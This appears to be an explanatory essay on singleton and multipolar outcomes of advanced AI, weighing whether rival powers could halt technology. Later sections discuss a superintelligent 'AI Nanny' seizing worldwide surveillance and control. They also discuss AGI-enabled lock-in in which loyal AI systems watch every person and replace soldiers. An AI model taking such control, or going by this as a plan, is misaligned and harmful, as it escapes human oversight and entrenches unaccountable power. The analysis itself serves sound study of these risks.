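# Multipolar and singleton outcomes for advanced AI, and whether competition keeps technology advancing

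## Singletons, multipolar worlds and what it means for technology to keep going

Advanced AI could give one developer, or the government behind it, a lead that nobody else can close, and with it the final say over everyone. Or several developers might stay close enough that power stays divided among rivals, as it is among states today. Writers on the long-term future call the first outcome a singleton and the second a multipolar world.

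Whether the world becomes multipolar or comes under a single authority may affect whether technology keeps advancing. Many people argue that in a multipolar world, any power that stopped developing technology would fall behind and be at its rivals' mercy, so none would stop and only a catastrophe could end development. They think a single authority could choose to stop because it would have no rivals. Some critics think rivals could agree to stop, while others doubt that a world authority would want to. Invention might also gradually stop without a decision or a catastrophe.

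### One agency at the top

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

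Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work), provided that nothing else could threaten the machine or thwart its plans. His oddest example has no ruler. If the followers of a moral code give one another preferential treatment, then once enough people have joined and can check on each other well enough, the holdouts do better by joining too, and the code may spread to everybody. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code prescribes enough to coordinate the behaviour of world society. He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values.

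In his account, these cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly on its own behalf but helps bring about a result that all of them would rather avoid. Arms races are the standard example. Giving up a technology that every rival wants is another, which is why the concept often comes up in arguments about stopping technology.

Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on the term, uses a looser test, under which humanity need only "behave roughly like a coherent agent". By that test, it is debatable whether a treaty that rivals enforce on one another would make them a singleton. Bostrom's two powers give a clearer test, since the order, whatever its form, must be able to defeat every challenge to it.

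Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It can contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants may elect the people who run it. A superintelligent machine running a singleton might be almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. It might even encourage variety deliberately. So a world with millions of AI systems that trade, compete and invent can still be a singleton, if they are all subject to an authority they cannot overturn. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that under a singleton, owners keep their property only as long as the singleton allows it.

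### Many companies, many states, many machines

A multipolar world is one in which two or more independent powers persist and none can impose its will on the rest. Scholars of international relations use the word more narrowly. They call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar according to whether it has one centre of power, two, or more than two, though some writers use "multipolar" for anything with more than one (Leo and Pablo 2022). The broader sense is common in writing about AI. Raemon and Dakara's *Multipolar Scenarios* requires only that no single AI or agent takes over the world, so a standoff between the United States and China alone would count. A world that is unipolar in the textbook sense need not be a singleton, because the lone superpower may still face smaller states whose nuclear weapons it cannot ignore.

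Today's world is multipolar in the wide sense. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes it as a "semi-anarchic default condition" in which states cannot reliably stop every dangerous act on their own territory, no dependable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, and people and governments act from very different motives. A multipolar world could have much stronger common institutions than this one and still have no single power in control.

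Whether a world is multipolar also depends on which actors one counts, because power can be divided at one level and concentrated at another. If ten AI companies competed fiercely inside one country, and that country's government came to dominate all the others, the result would be a singleton with a competitive market inside it. Conversely, one company might corner the world's most advanced AI without governing anything, since it would still answer to a state. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), the research group Forethought considered which kind of organisation might become a de facto world government by being first to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what human minds can do). It judged a private company the least likely, because the company's own government starts with far more hard power, can watch what the company does, and can take it over if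 it grows too strong. A government project has no such overseer, though other countries might check it by threatening war or by withholding components that chipmakers need. Such checks fail against a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals.

The number of AI systems can be a poor guide to the number of independent powers. A developer may run a million copies of one model, all under its orders, and they would act as one power. If rival states each ran their own copies, the world would look multipolar, but if the copies had common goals and acted on them together, they would come close to Bostrom's case of converging values. Where the systems really are independent, their number matters. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* contrasts an "AI-oligopoly", a few systems in a fairly stable balance, with a "fully diluted" world of almost countless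 systems, where the tools of economics and evolution fit better than those of game theory. A few powers could at least try to negotiate a stop to technological development, but it is hard to see who would negotiate one in a fully diluted world.

### The completion conjecture and its "if"

Arguments about the future of technology often rely on what Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, named the technological completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless efforts to develop science and technology effectively cease. He defines technology very broadly as useful information that one generation can pass to the next, so it includes language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as the know-how for building tractors.

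He pictures this as someone pouring sand into a large but finite box. The sand stands for research effort and the space in the box for possible capabilities. How the sand is poured determines where the piles rise first, but the box will fill if the pouring continues. The picture assumes that neglected technologies tend to become easier to develop while nobody works on them. General advances in instruments and understanding may open an indirect route, or make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

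The conjecture could turn out to be false, so it is not a tautology. Physics might allow some capability that no amount of effort could reach. Or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even while other research continues, as would happen if a ban on one kind of weapon held forever. The version in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* entry is stronger and easier to refute, since it covers every capability that physics allows. Bostrom included only important and basic capabilities, and he accepted that a reader might find the general idea plausible and still look for exceptions.

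For the argument about competition, the conjecture's condition matters more than its exceptions. The conjecture applies only if technological development does not effectively cease, and it gives no reason to think that development will continue. As Bostrom himself points out, someone can accept the conjecture and still expect research to end next century with most possible technologies undeveloped. Competition is supposed to be the reason why somebody will always continue development. If somebody does so for long enough, and the conjecture is true, the world reaches technological maturity, the state in which people have nearly all the capabilities that physics allows.

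Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families:

- Extinction: humanity dies out, without any meaningful continuation.
- Recurrent collapse: civilisation falls, recovers and falls again indefinitely, and its technology never leaves a fairly narrow band.
- Plateau: technology levels off for good, either near its present level or somewhat above it.
- Posthumanity: technology changes the human condition at its root, for instance by raising life expectancy above 500 years or the population above a trillion.

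A peaceful end to development would be one of the plateau scenarios. Bostrom considers three explanations for a plateau and finds none of them convincing: further progress is physically impossible, the remaining steps are too difficult, or humanity decides to stop. The third is a case of relinquishment, which means deliberately not developing a technology that one could develop. It would produce a plateau only if it were worldwide and permanent.

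### Three claims inside one argument

The popular argument combines three claims that need separate evidence. The speed claim is that competition makes technology advance faster than it would under one authority. The no-stopping claim is that nobody in a multipolar world can deliberately bring technological development to a lasting halt. The catastrophe claim is that, given competition, only a catastrophe could plausibly end technological development.

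Some of these claims can be true while others are false, though people who accept one tend to accept them all. Two blocs might race for thirty years, advancing much faster than a world government would have, and then sign a ban with inspections that holds. In that case the speed claim is true and the no-stopping claim is false. Rivals might instead hide their results, repeat one another's experiments and sabotage one another's laboratories. The speed claim would then be false, because a single authority that pooled the work would have gone faster. The no-stopping claim could still be true if each rival were too frightened to stop. The catastrophe claim could be true as well, if development continued slowly until a war ended it.

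The catastrophe claim is the most sweeping. It implies the no-stopping claim, because if only a catastrophe can end development, a decision cannot. It also rules out every other ending, which may well be wrong even where nobody is able to call a halt. Development might gradually stop because each discovery took more resources than the last, or because too few people remained to do the research. It might also finish, since little is left to develop at technological maturity. The claim also applies only "given competition". If one power defeats or absorbs the rest, that condition no longer holds, so a halt ordered by the resulting singleton would not be evidence against the claim.

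The catastrophe claim also depends on what "catastrophe" means. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom writes that a complete stop to technological development would be harmful enough to amount to an existential catastrophe itself, a term he uses for human extinction and for any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. By that definition every such halt is a catastrophe, even one the whole world had voted for, so the claim is true by definition. The claim is worth arguing about only if it concerns destructive events. It could use Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, which is an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or as a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

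These claims therefore require different evidence. Testing the speed claim requires comparing places or periods with many competing powers to those with one. A single lasting halt among rivals would refute the no-stopping claim, although people could argue at length about what counts as lasting. Establishing the catastrophe claim would require ruling out every other ending, which no list of past races can do.

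### Slowing, pausing and halting

People who talk of stopping AI may mean a slowdown, a pause or a halt. A slowdown lowers the rate of development. In a pause, developers stop for a fixed time, or until they have met some condition, and then resume. A halt is a lasting, worldwide end to technological development. The completion conjecture applies only if development does not effectively cease, and only a halt would make that condition false. During a slowdown development continues, so if the conjecture is true, the same capabilities are still reached, but later.

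A slowdown can fall far short of a stop. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a July 2026 proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would keep scaling up their systems, but over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. In the slowdown that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe in their notes to a podcast interview, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. They expect it to feel faster than any period in human history. Such a deal would show that rivals can restrain themselves, but it would not contradict the claim that technology won't stop advancing.

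The breadth of a halt matters as well as its duration. Bostrom calls a general stop "hardly realistic", because he defines technology so broadly that stopping it would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He does see a case for limited curtailment, and suggests discouraging research into laser isotope separation, a technique that could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs. A permanent ban on advanced AI alone would also be a limited curtailment, so it would refute the claim that AI development won't stop, but not the same claim about technology in general. The completion conjecture implies that narrow bans get harder to maintain. As neighbouring fields improve, the forbidden technology gets easier to build, so the ban has to hold against more and more people who could break it.

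Technology can keep advancing without making life better, so Bostrom writes of "technological development" rather than "progress". In his later paper he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Having a capability also doesn't determine how people will use it, or whether they will use it at all. He argues that even if every possible technology will eventually be invented, the order can matter a great deal, and it is best for a protective technology to come before the destructive one it guards against. A delay of a few years could be enough to get them in that order, even though it wouldn't halt technological development.

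## The case that competition keeps technology going

What happens to a country that gives up a useful technology depends largely on what its neighbours do. The case that rivals cannot stop developing technology rests on the penalties a power faces if it stops alone, how little each power can know about the others, and how many powers there are. Some of the best arguments come from works on other subjects, such as the fall of the Maya cities.

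### What happens to a state that falls behind

Bostrom describes several processes that limit the damage in a divided world when one state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Competitors may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Technology may filter in from abroad, and the sight of more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. Bostrom argues that a bad singleton would lack these protections because it would have no outside world to correct it. But the same processes would work against a state that stagnated on purpose.

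Invasion threatens the abstaining state even if every citizen supports the ban. Emigration, smuggling and revolution depend on citizens who oppose the ban, such as engineers who would rather work abroad. All of these processes require at least one other state that kept developing the technology. If every state stopped together, no state would be overtaken, and citizens would have no more prosperous neighbour to envy. These processes therefore explain why a lone abstainer would probably fail or give in, but not what would happen if all states stopped together.

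Over centuries and across many states, these pressures add up to a kind of natural selection that nobody has to intend. Societies that adopt technologies useful in war and trade grow, conquer or attract imitators, while those that refuse shrink, submit or change their minds. Historians who study a single invention often find that people fought over it and that it could have turned out differently. They can be right even if competition settles the broad direction. A kingdom may have been able to choose which firearms to buy and who could carry them, but it could do without firearms only if no armed neighbour could reach it.

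This kind of selection applies only to technologies that make a society stronger. A country could give up supersonic airliners permanently without becoming easier to conquer. The argument therefore explains much better why nobody can abandon weapons, energy or computing than why development would continue in fields that bring no such advantage.

Milner and Solstad test the idea statistically in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that new technology nearly always hurts somebody, that the losers lobby against it, and that governments can oblige them in many ways, from import restrictions to prohibitive safety standards. Governments still let it in, they argue, because fear of other states can outweigh the lobbying. They quote Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and must catch up in ten years or "go under".

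In their mathematical model, a government decides how far to support a new technology. Established firms offer it political support to block the technology, and consumers offer support to allow it. The country may then enter a dispute with another state, which it is more likely to win if it has adopted more technology. Serious disputes are more common between states of similar strength, because neither side clearly has to back down. An even spread of power therefore makes new technology more valuable to the government. It also weakens the firms' opposition, because they too suffer if their country loses.

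Milner and Solstad tested the prediction on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how concentrated world power was each year from states' shares of resources such as steel production, energy use and military personnel. When concentration was one standard deviation below its average, units of a technology per person grew by about 5.6% a year, compared with 4.26% at average concentration. That difference was larger than those they found for war, civil war or a change in the type of government.

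This is good evidence that rivalry speeds up the spread of technology, but it has limits. A world in which one state held everything would score 1 on the index, and the actual scores ran from 0.22 to 0.42. These scores all describe multipolar worlds, some more divided than others, so any conclusion about a singleton is an extrapolation. World power also shifts slowly, and the index rose most sharply after major wars. The two centuries of data therefore contain few such shifts, even though they include many thousands of observations of technologies such as tractors and telephones. Finally, growth was slower with less rivalry, at 4.26% a year instead of 5.6%, but it came nowhere near stopping.

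### Adopting technology and inventing it

Milner and Solstad say they studied the adoption of technology, not its invention. The two can differ, because few countries invent much and most governments keep up by buying or copying technology from abroad. The seven largest industrialised countries accounted for about 84% of the world's research and development spending in 1995. In most other countries, foreign technology accounts for around 90% or more of the productivity growth that comes from technology.

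A government afraid of its neighbours wants existing technology, such as railways. It gains much less from funding physics research that may prove useful in forty years and that its rivals can read about in a journal, so each government would prefer that another fund it. In principle, competition could therefore spread existing inventions quickly while the research behind new ones dwindled. Adoption would appear strong for a few decades, then stop once every country had copied the existing inventions.

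The leading powers are the exception, since they have nobody to copy. The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor, whom Milner and Solstad cite, argues that "creative insecurity" drives states to invent as well as adopt whenever threats from abroad outweigh the domestic drawbacks of change. Leaders who believe that science produces weapons will fund it, as they funded physics after 1945. But the pressure to do basic research then depends on how useful leaders believe it is and how long they are willing to wait. That pressure is strongest where a discovery quickly becomes an advantage, as it does in much AI research, and weaker in much of pure science, where it does not.

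### Why equal rivals cannot drop out

A race can continue even after it stops benefiting those in it. In *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter treats bureaucracies, armies, irrigation works and specialised training, which he collectively calls complexity, as investments that a society makes to solve its problems. A society first adopts the solutions that take the fewest resources, so each further investment tends to bring a smaller return. Eventually people would be better off with a simpler society, and an isolated society may then break up. Tainter regards such a collapse as a way of economising that may benefit much of the population.

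A society cannot take that way out if its neighbours are roughly as strong as it is. Tainter, following the archaeologist Colin Renfrew, calls such societies peer polities. A state that simplified itself would risk domination by another, so in his words, "Complexity must be maintained regardless of cost." His main example is Europe over the past 1,500 years, where the failure of one state only led to the expansion of another. Byzantium could not collapse as the western Roman Empire had, because Persia would have taken its territory. Peasants had little reason to withdraw their support from a lord when another would replace him, and more reason to demand a share of power.

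Tainter's argument supports the case for competition by explaining why a race between peers can continue even after both sides find it ruinous, because a side that drops out risks being conquered. But Tainter writes about organisation, which can grow without much invention. The Maya states, for example, devoted a lot of resources to warfare and monuments.

States that cannot stop competing can still collapse. The Maya states competed for centuries and then collapsed within a few decades of one another, and Tainter suggests that the Mycenaean states of Bronze Age Greece did the same. No state could withdraw alone, so they exhausted themselves together, and no outside power was near enough and strong enough to take them over. This fits the claim that only a catastrophe ends a competition, but here the competition caused the catastrophe. The argument also leaves out the possibility that peers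 might agree to cut back together.

### Restraint that rivals cannot see

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that if machines of greater than human intelligence are possible, people will build them, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so passing laws against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

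The argument does not explain why fear would lead governments to race rather than agree to a ban. If every government were in deadly fear of the same machine, each would have a strong reason to stop the others from building it, as well as a reason to build it first. Fear would fail to produce a ban only if the governments could not enforce one, most likely because they could not see what their rivals were doing. A government that cannot tell whether a rival is holding back or hiding its work has to prepare for the worst. If the rival notices those preparations, it has evidence that the ban is failing.

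Another part of Vinge's essay suggests why inspection would be difficult, though he did not discuss inspection himself. He thought that superhuman intelligence might come from AI, from computer networks, or from closer links between people and computers. Much of that work was already going on, he wrote, mostly without its developers recognising where it could lead. An inspector cannot easily enforce a ban on work that its own developers do not recognise. Someone would have to decide whether a better tool for engineers counted as forbidden research, and rivals would have strong reasons to disagree.

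He also doubted that builders could make such machines safe by giving them strict rules. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous version. If so, competition would undermine partial restraint as well as a complete ban. This argument assumes that safety is a competitive disadvantage. Where an unreliable machine is also a bad product or a bad weapon, competition favours safer machines.

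### A race between two powers

Game theory gives exact conditions under which two rivals will race. Suppose powers A and B must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop a new technology or hold back. A's payoff comes first in each cell below.

| | B holds back | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A develops** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by developing and 3 by holding back. If B develops, A gets 1 by developing and 0 by holding back. Developing therefore dominates, meaning that A does better by developing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both develop and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are arbitrary, since developing dominates whenever a lead is worth more than mutual restraint and a race is better than being left behind.

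But governments choose repeatedly, and each can respond to what the other did. Suppose both begin by holding back, and each will develop the technology from then on if it catches the other cheating. Suppose also that each values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's. A government that cheats gets 4 a year instead of 3 until it is caught, and 1 a year after that. If detection takes *k* years, holding back is worth at least as much as cheating when 0.9 to the power *k* is at least one third. This is true for delays of up to ten years, so even rather poor inspection could sustain the agreement.

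That result assumes that the honest power can still catch up when it discovers the truth. If the cheat's head start gives it a decisive strategic advantage, the threat to resume development is empty and the game again comes down to a single choice. Fast progress makes this more likely. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade. At that pace, one year of secret development would produce a lead that would take more than ten years to build at today's pace.

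The table also leaves out the risk that developing the technology causes a disaster. Suppose each power that develops it has a probability *d* of causing one, independently of the other, and that a disaster leaves both powers with −10 instead of the payoffs in the table. Developing alone is then worth 4 − 14*d* on average, so if its rival holds back, A does better to hold back too once *d* exceeds 1/14 (about 7%). If its rival develops, A's entry would add a second source of danger, and A does better to hold back once *d* exceeds 1/11 (about 9%).

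If *d* is below 7%, both powers race. Between 7% and 9%, each prefers to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 9%, neither would develop the technology even if the other did. A worse disaster lowers both thresholds, and if a disaster is valued at −100, each is about 1%. The argument that rivals must race therefore depends on the belief that the technology is fairly safe to develop. But governments act on their own estimates of the danger, so one that thinks *d* is tiny will race whatever the true figure is.

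### Many actors and many years

Abstention looks much harder to sustain with more actors. Suppose that each actor able to develop a forbidden technology abstains each year with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that *n* actors all abstain for *t* years is 0.99 to the power *n* × *t*. Over 50 years, that is 0.605 for one actor, 0.366 for two, and about 0.00004 for twenty. For twenty actors to have an even chance of all abstaining for 50 years, each would have to lapse less than once in 1,400 years on average.

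This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that actors decide independently. Governments read the same news, fear the same accidents and watch one another, so their decisions tend to be correlated. Suppose a ban is equally likely to be solid, with each actor's yearly risk of lapsing at 0.01%, or shaky, with the risk at 1.99%. The average risk is still 1%, but the chance that all twenty actors abstain for 50 years rises to about 45%, nearly all of it from the case in which the ban is solid. Correlation can also make lapses more likely, since a rumour that one government is cheating may raise the risk for all of them at once.

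The calculation also counts the first lapse as the end of abstention, although the other actors might respond in time. If they caught and reversed nine lapses in ten, the chance of abstention lasting 50 years among twenty actors would rise from 0.00004 to about 0.37. Enforcement may also be easier with fewer leading powers. Milner and Solstad point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology, and argue that a larger number of powerful states would find it harder to control what each of them sells. However, the superpowers were restraining other countries while keeping their own arsenals.

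### When the most optimistic actor decides

Having many actors causes a problem even when they all want the same thing. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, and each judges separately whether the action would do more good than harm. The action goes ahead if even one member judges it beneficial, so the outcome depends on the most favourable estimate, which in a large group is likely to be too favourable.

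Suppose that releasing a technology would do harm, with a true value of −1, and that each actor's estimate of this value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake rises to 58% with five independent actors and 97% with twenty. This can happen even if none of them is greedy, reckless or afraid of a rival. For the same reason, in the race between two powers, the government with the lowest estimate of *d* is the most likely to start.

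An actor who knows about the curse can correct for it. If nineteen well-informed others have looked at the same technology and left it alone, their restraint is evidence that the twentieth has misjudged it. The group could also agree to act only on a majority vote. These remedies work best among people who trust each other's motives, and a government may suspect that its rivals are urging caution to get ahead. The bias can also reverse. If every developer needed a machine that only one firm could make, that firm could block development alone, and the most pessimistic judgement would count for too much.

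### What a lasting stop would require

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom argues that anyone who expects humanity to give up developing new technology must explain how several conditions would be met. Unwillingness to continue would have to grow strong enough to overcome a process of invention that now seems inexorable. The halt would have to take effect everywhere, so that no country or underground movement could continue the research. It would have to last for at least tens of thousands of years, and its cause could not itself transform the human condition. Bostrom allows that the halt could be an unintended effect of institutions or attitudes rather than a deliberate decision.

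Competition most directly makes it harder to get every country to stop, but a single authority would also struggle to make the stop permanent. By the arithmetic above, even one actor with a 1% risk of lapsing each year has a less than even chance of abstaining for 70 years. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.007%, or one lapse in roughly 14,000 years, while recorded history covers only about 5,000. Anyone who concludes from these odds that rivals cannot stop forever should be nearly as doubtful that a world government could.

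Bostrom's last requirement concerns only whether technology could level off while human life remained recognisably human. He suspected that worldwide surveillance or mind control would change human life too deeply for that. The requirement therefore doesn't rule out using such means to end research, but it does suggest that a permanent stop would have to come late, after people had developed the technology to enforce it.

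An enforcer strong enough to bind every country might also end the multipolar world, because it would be a singleton if no state could resist it on any matter. But an inspectorate with power over one technology, and none over taxes or territory, would not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton. If states could create such an inspectorate and keep it within those limits, they could hold that technology back and remain rivals in everything else.

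## Whether a single world authority would stop technology

A world authority with no rivals would avoid nearly all the dangers an individual state faces if it stops inventing. But it would still need a reason to stop, and it would have to keep to that decision for far longer than any government has lasted.

### Rulers with no rivals

The established firms in Milner and Solstad's model would still lobby against new technologies under a world government, but that government would have no foreign rivals to give it a reason to overrule them. Bans could accumulate even if nobody opposed technology in general, because each threatened industry would only need to block the technology that would replace it.

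Rulers may also fear that inventions will change what their people believe. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that the printing press helped Protestantism to spread, and that farming probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. A government that wants to protect its creed has some reason to distrust inventions whose effects on opinion it cannot foresee, though it may have to accept them anyway if it has armed neighbours.

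A world state would also have no thriving neighbour whose example could prompt reform. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people in freer societies were richer and happier. People in a world state could still compare their lives with their grandparents', so stagnation would be easier to hide than decline.

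### Ending science in the name of safety

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, thinks that a world state would end science in the name of safety. He made the argument in religious terms in four private lectures in San Francisco in 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science".

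Thiel's argument, apart from its theology, is that fear could lead people to consent to a world government. Someone talks constantly about catastrophe, frightened people accept a world government that promises "peace and safety", and that government then uses its power to stop research. Thiel named the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as advocates of such a government. He also thinks parts of it already exist in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions.

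In a later essay, Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe describe the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who builds a worldwide system of regulation. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) objects that this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose investments benefit from light regulation. This conflict of interest is a reason to be wary of Thiel's judgement, though he could still be right.

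A bigger problem with the argument is that a government could take power to prevent particular dangers without having any reason to end science as a whole. Bostrom, for example, considers a complete stop to technological development an existential catastrophe. A government that gained power because people were afraid might keep finding new dangers and ban more research every year. But it would also want vaccines and other protection against those dangers, and it would need ever better surveillance to enforce its bans. Thiel's route therefore seems more likely to lead to state control of science than to the end of it.

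### A machine built to cause delay

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed building something close to what Thiel fears. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. This "AI Nanny" would prevent anyone from building a far more intelligent machine until people knew how to do so safely. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

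Goertzel thinks the present world cannot stop technology. If the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he writes, China and Russia would most likely see a fantastic opportunity. He also expects destructive technology to need less and less money and skill, while human regulators fall further behind. So he wants a machine, the Nanny, to enforce limits on technology, and accepts that this would require something like a world government. Either one party would install the Nanny without asking the others, or the most powerful governments would cooperate far more closely than they do today.

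The Nanny would not end technological development. Its instructions include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water, housing and computers, which would take a great deal of invention. It would block only technologies that threatened its ability to achieve its goals. Goertzel thinks a permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be undesirable. However, his later paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a Nanny designed to prevent runaway machine intelligence forever.

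How the Nanny interpreted its instructions might determine whether the delay lasted 200 years or forever. The AI meant to replace it is also the technology most able to threaten its control, so the Nanny would have to suppress that technology for most of the period and then allow it in time for the handover. Goertzel would instruct the Nanny to stay open to the possibility that it had misunderstood its goals, but he admits that it could misunderstand this instruction too.

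The Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI* reports a reply from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who think that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems involved in building a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, the Nanny would provide little extra time, because people would have to do the hard work before they could switch it on. Goertzel finds their claim implausible because the Nanny would be built not to radically redesign itself, and he thinks a machine's goals are much harder to keep fixed when it does.

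### How AI could make an order last

A single authority would be unlikely to keep a ban for thousands of years if the ban had even a small chance of lapsing each year. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make an institution reliable enough to last for millions of years. They study lock-in, in which some feature of the world, such as who rules or by which values, is very likely to persist for a very long time.

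An institution meant to last must first preserve its goals. Writing does this badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a dilemma created by a new technology. With AGI, the founders could store entire minds, such as emulations of their own brains or AI systems that had spent years learning what the founders meant. Their successors could start a fresh copy whenever a question arose.

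Digital storage makes errors extremely rare if the institution keeps several copies and regularly corrects any that differ from the majority. Suppose that between checks each copy of a given bit has a 1% chance of corruption, independently of the others. The chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies, about 0.001% with five, and less than one in two billion with eleven. A single event such as a meteorite strike could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread its copies around the world, where only a global catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

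Machines must also act on the goals they store, and the authors are less certain about this. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. But an institution that already dominated the world would face an easier problem than today's developers. It would need only AI of roughly human ability, and it could ban competing systems, which would leave it free to use slow, expensive ones that it understood thoroughly.

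Even a loyal system might change its values as it learned. To prevent this, the institution could reset its working systems often and have less experienced copies supervise them. For an important decision, it could start several copies of the original mind, present the arguments to each in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions. If they still disagreed, it could choose a tolerable option and keep its systems from considering the question again.

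An institution that was very afraid of such drift could go further and forbid philosophy. At the extreme, it could stop technology and all other social change, so that its machines never faced a situation its founders had not considered. The authors present this as an option but doubt that purely technological progress would often change a system's values. The institution would be more likely to stop AI research, because its testers would then never have to examine a system more capable than themselves. A government might therefore freeze AI at a level it understood and let other research continue.

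Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. If it began with uncontested military and economic dominance, however acquired, it could run loyal AI systems that far outnumber people and assign one to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Two decades at the slow end of that range would reduce the annual cost to about $20 trillion, and AGI could make the world much richer in the meantime.

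The authors expect that much less surveillance would be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power, or escaping to parts of space it did not control. A ban on technology in general would require more surveillance, because research is harder to recognise than an army. AI inspectors who understood the research as well as the researchers did would have a better chance of enforcing it than human inspectors.

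### What used to bring governments down

The obvious objection is that every past attempt at permanent rule has failed. In response, *AGI and Lock-in* lists the causes that destabilised past states and examines whether each would still apply.

| Source of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Spanish conquerors and their local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government, which has no foreign neighbours |
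| Ageing and death | Communist leaders' successors changed course | Medicine that ends ageing, or AI systems that do not age |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Overwhelming dominance, or technological maturity |
| Revolt | Soldiers launched coups or let them happen | Loyal AI systems in place of soldiers and police |

The evidence on ageing is mixed. Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Both could be right if most dictators lose power long before old age, while a few unusually secure regimes change only when the leader dies. A singleton would presumably resemble those secure regimes.

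The authors think that once one coalition is dominant and has as many loyal AI systems as it wants, hardly any invention could let a powerless group overthrow it. They allow for exceptions, such as weapons of mass destruction and AI superior to the government's own. But in general, a government secure enough to enforce a permanent halt would have little to fear from new technology. A less secure government would have more reason to impose a halt but would be less likely to make it last.

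These claims are about feasibility. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say explicitly that they are not estimating how likely anyone is to build such an institution, and they allow that almost nobody might want one that its founders could not later change. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that even by stagnating completely. To last for billions of years, it would have to leave Earth before the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable, so it could not halt technology before it was able to build the ships.

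Holden Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in "most important century"* that a society that has not locked anything in keeps getting new chances to do so, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in could settle the matter indefinitely. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1% a year, the chance over a thousand years would be 63%. This assumes that the yearly chance doesn't fall, but it might if people built strong safeguards against permanent rule. The argument also covers lock-in of any kind, and a government could lock in its religion without stopping technological research.

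### Decay without a decision

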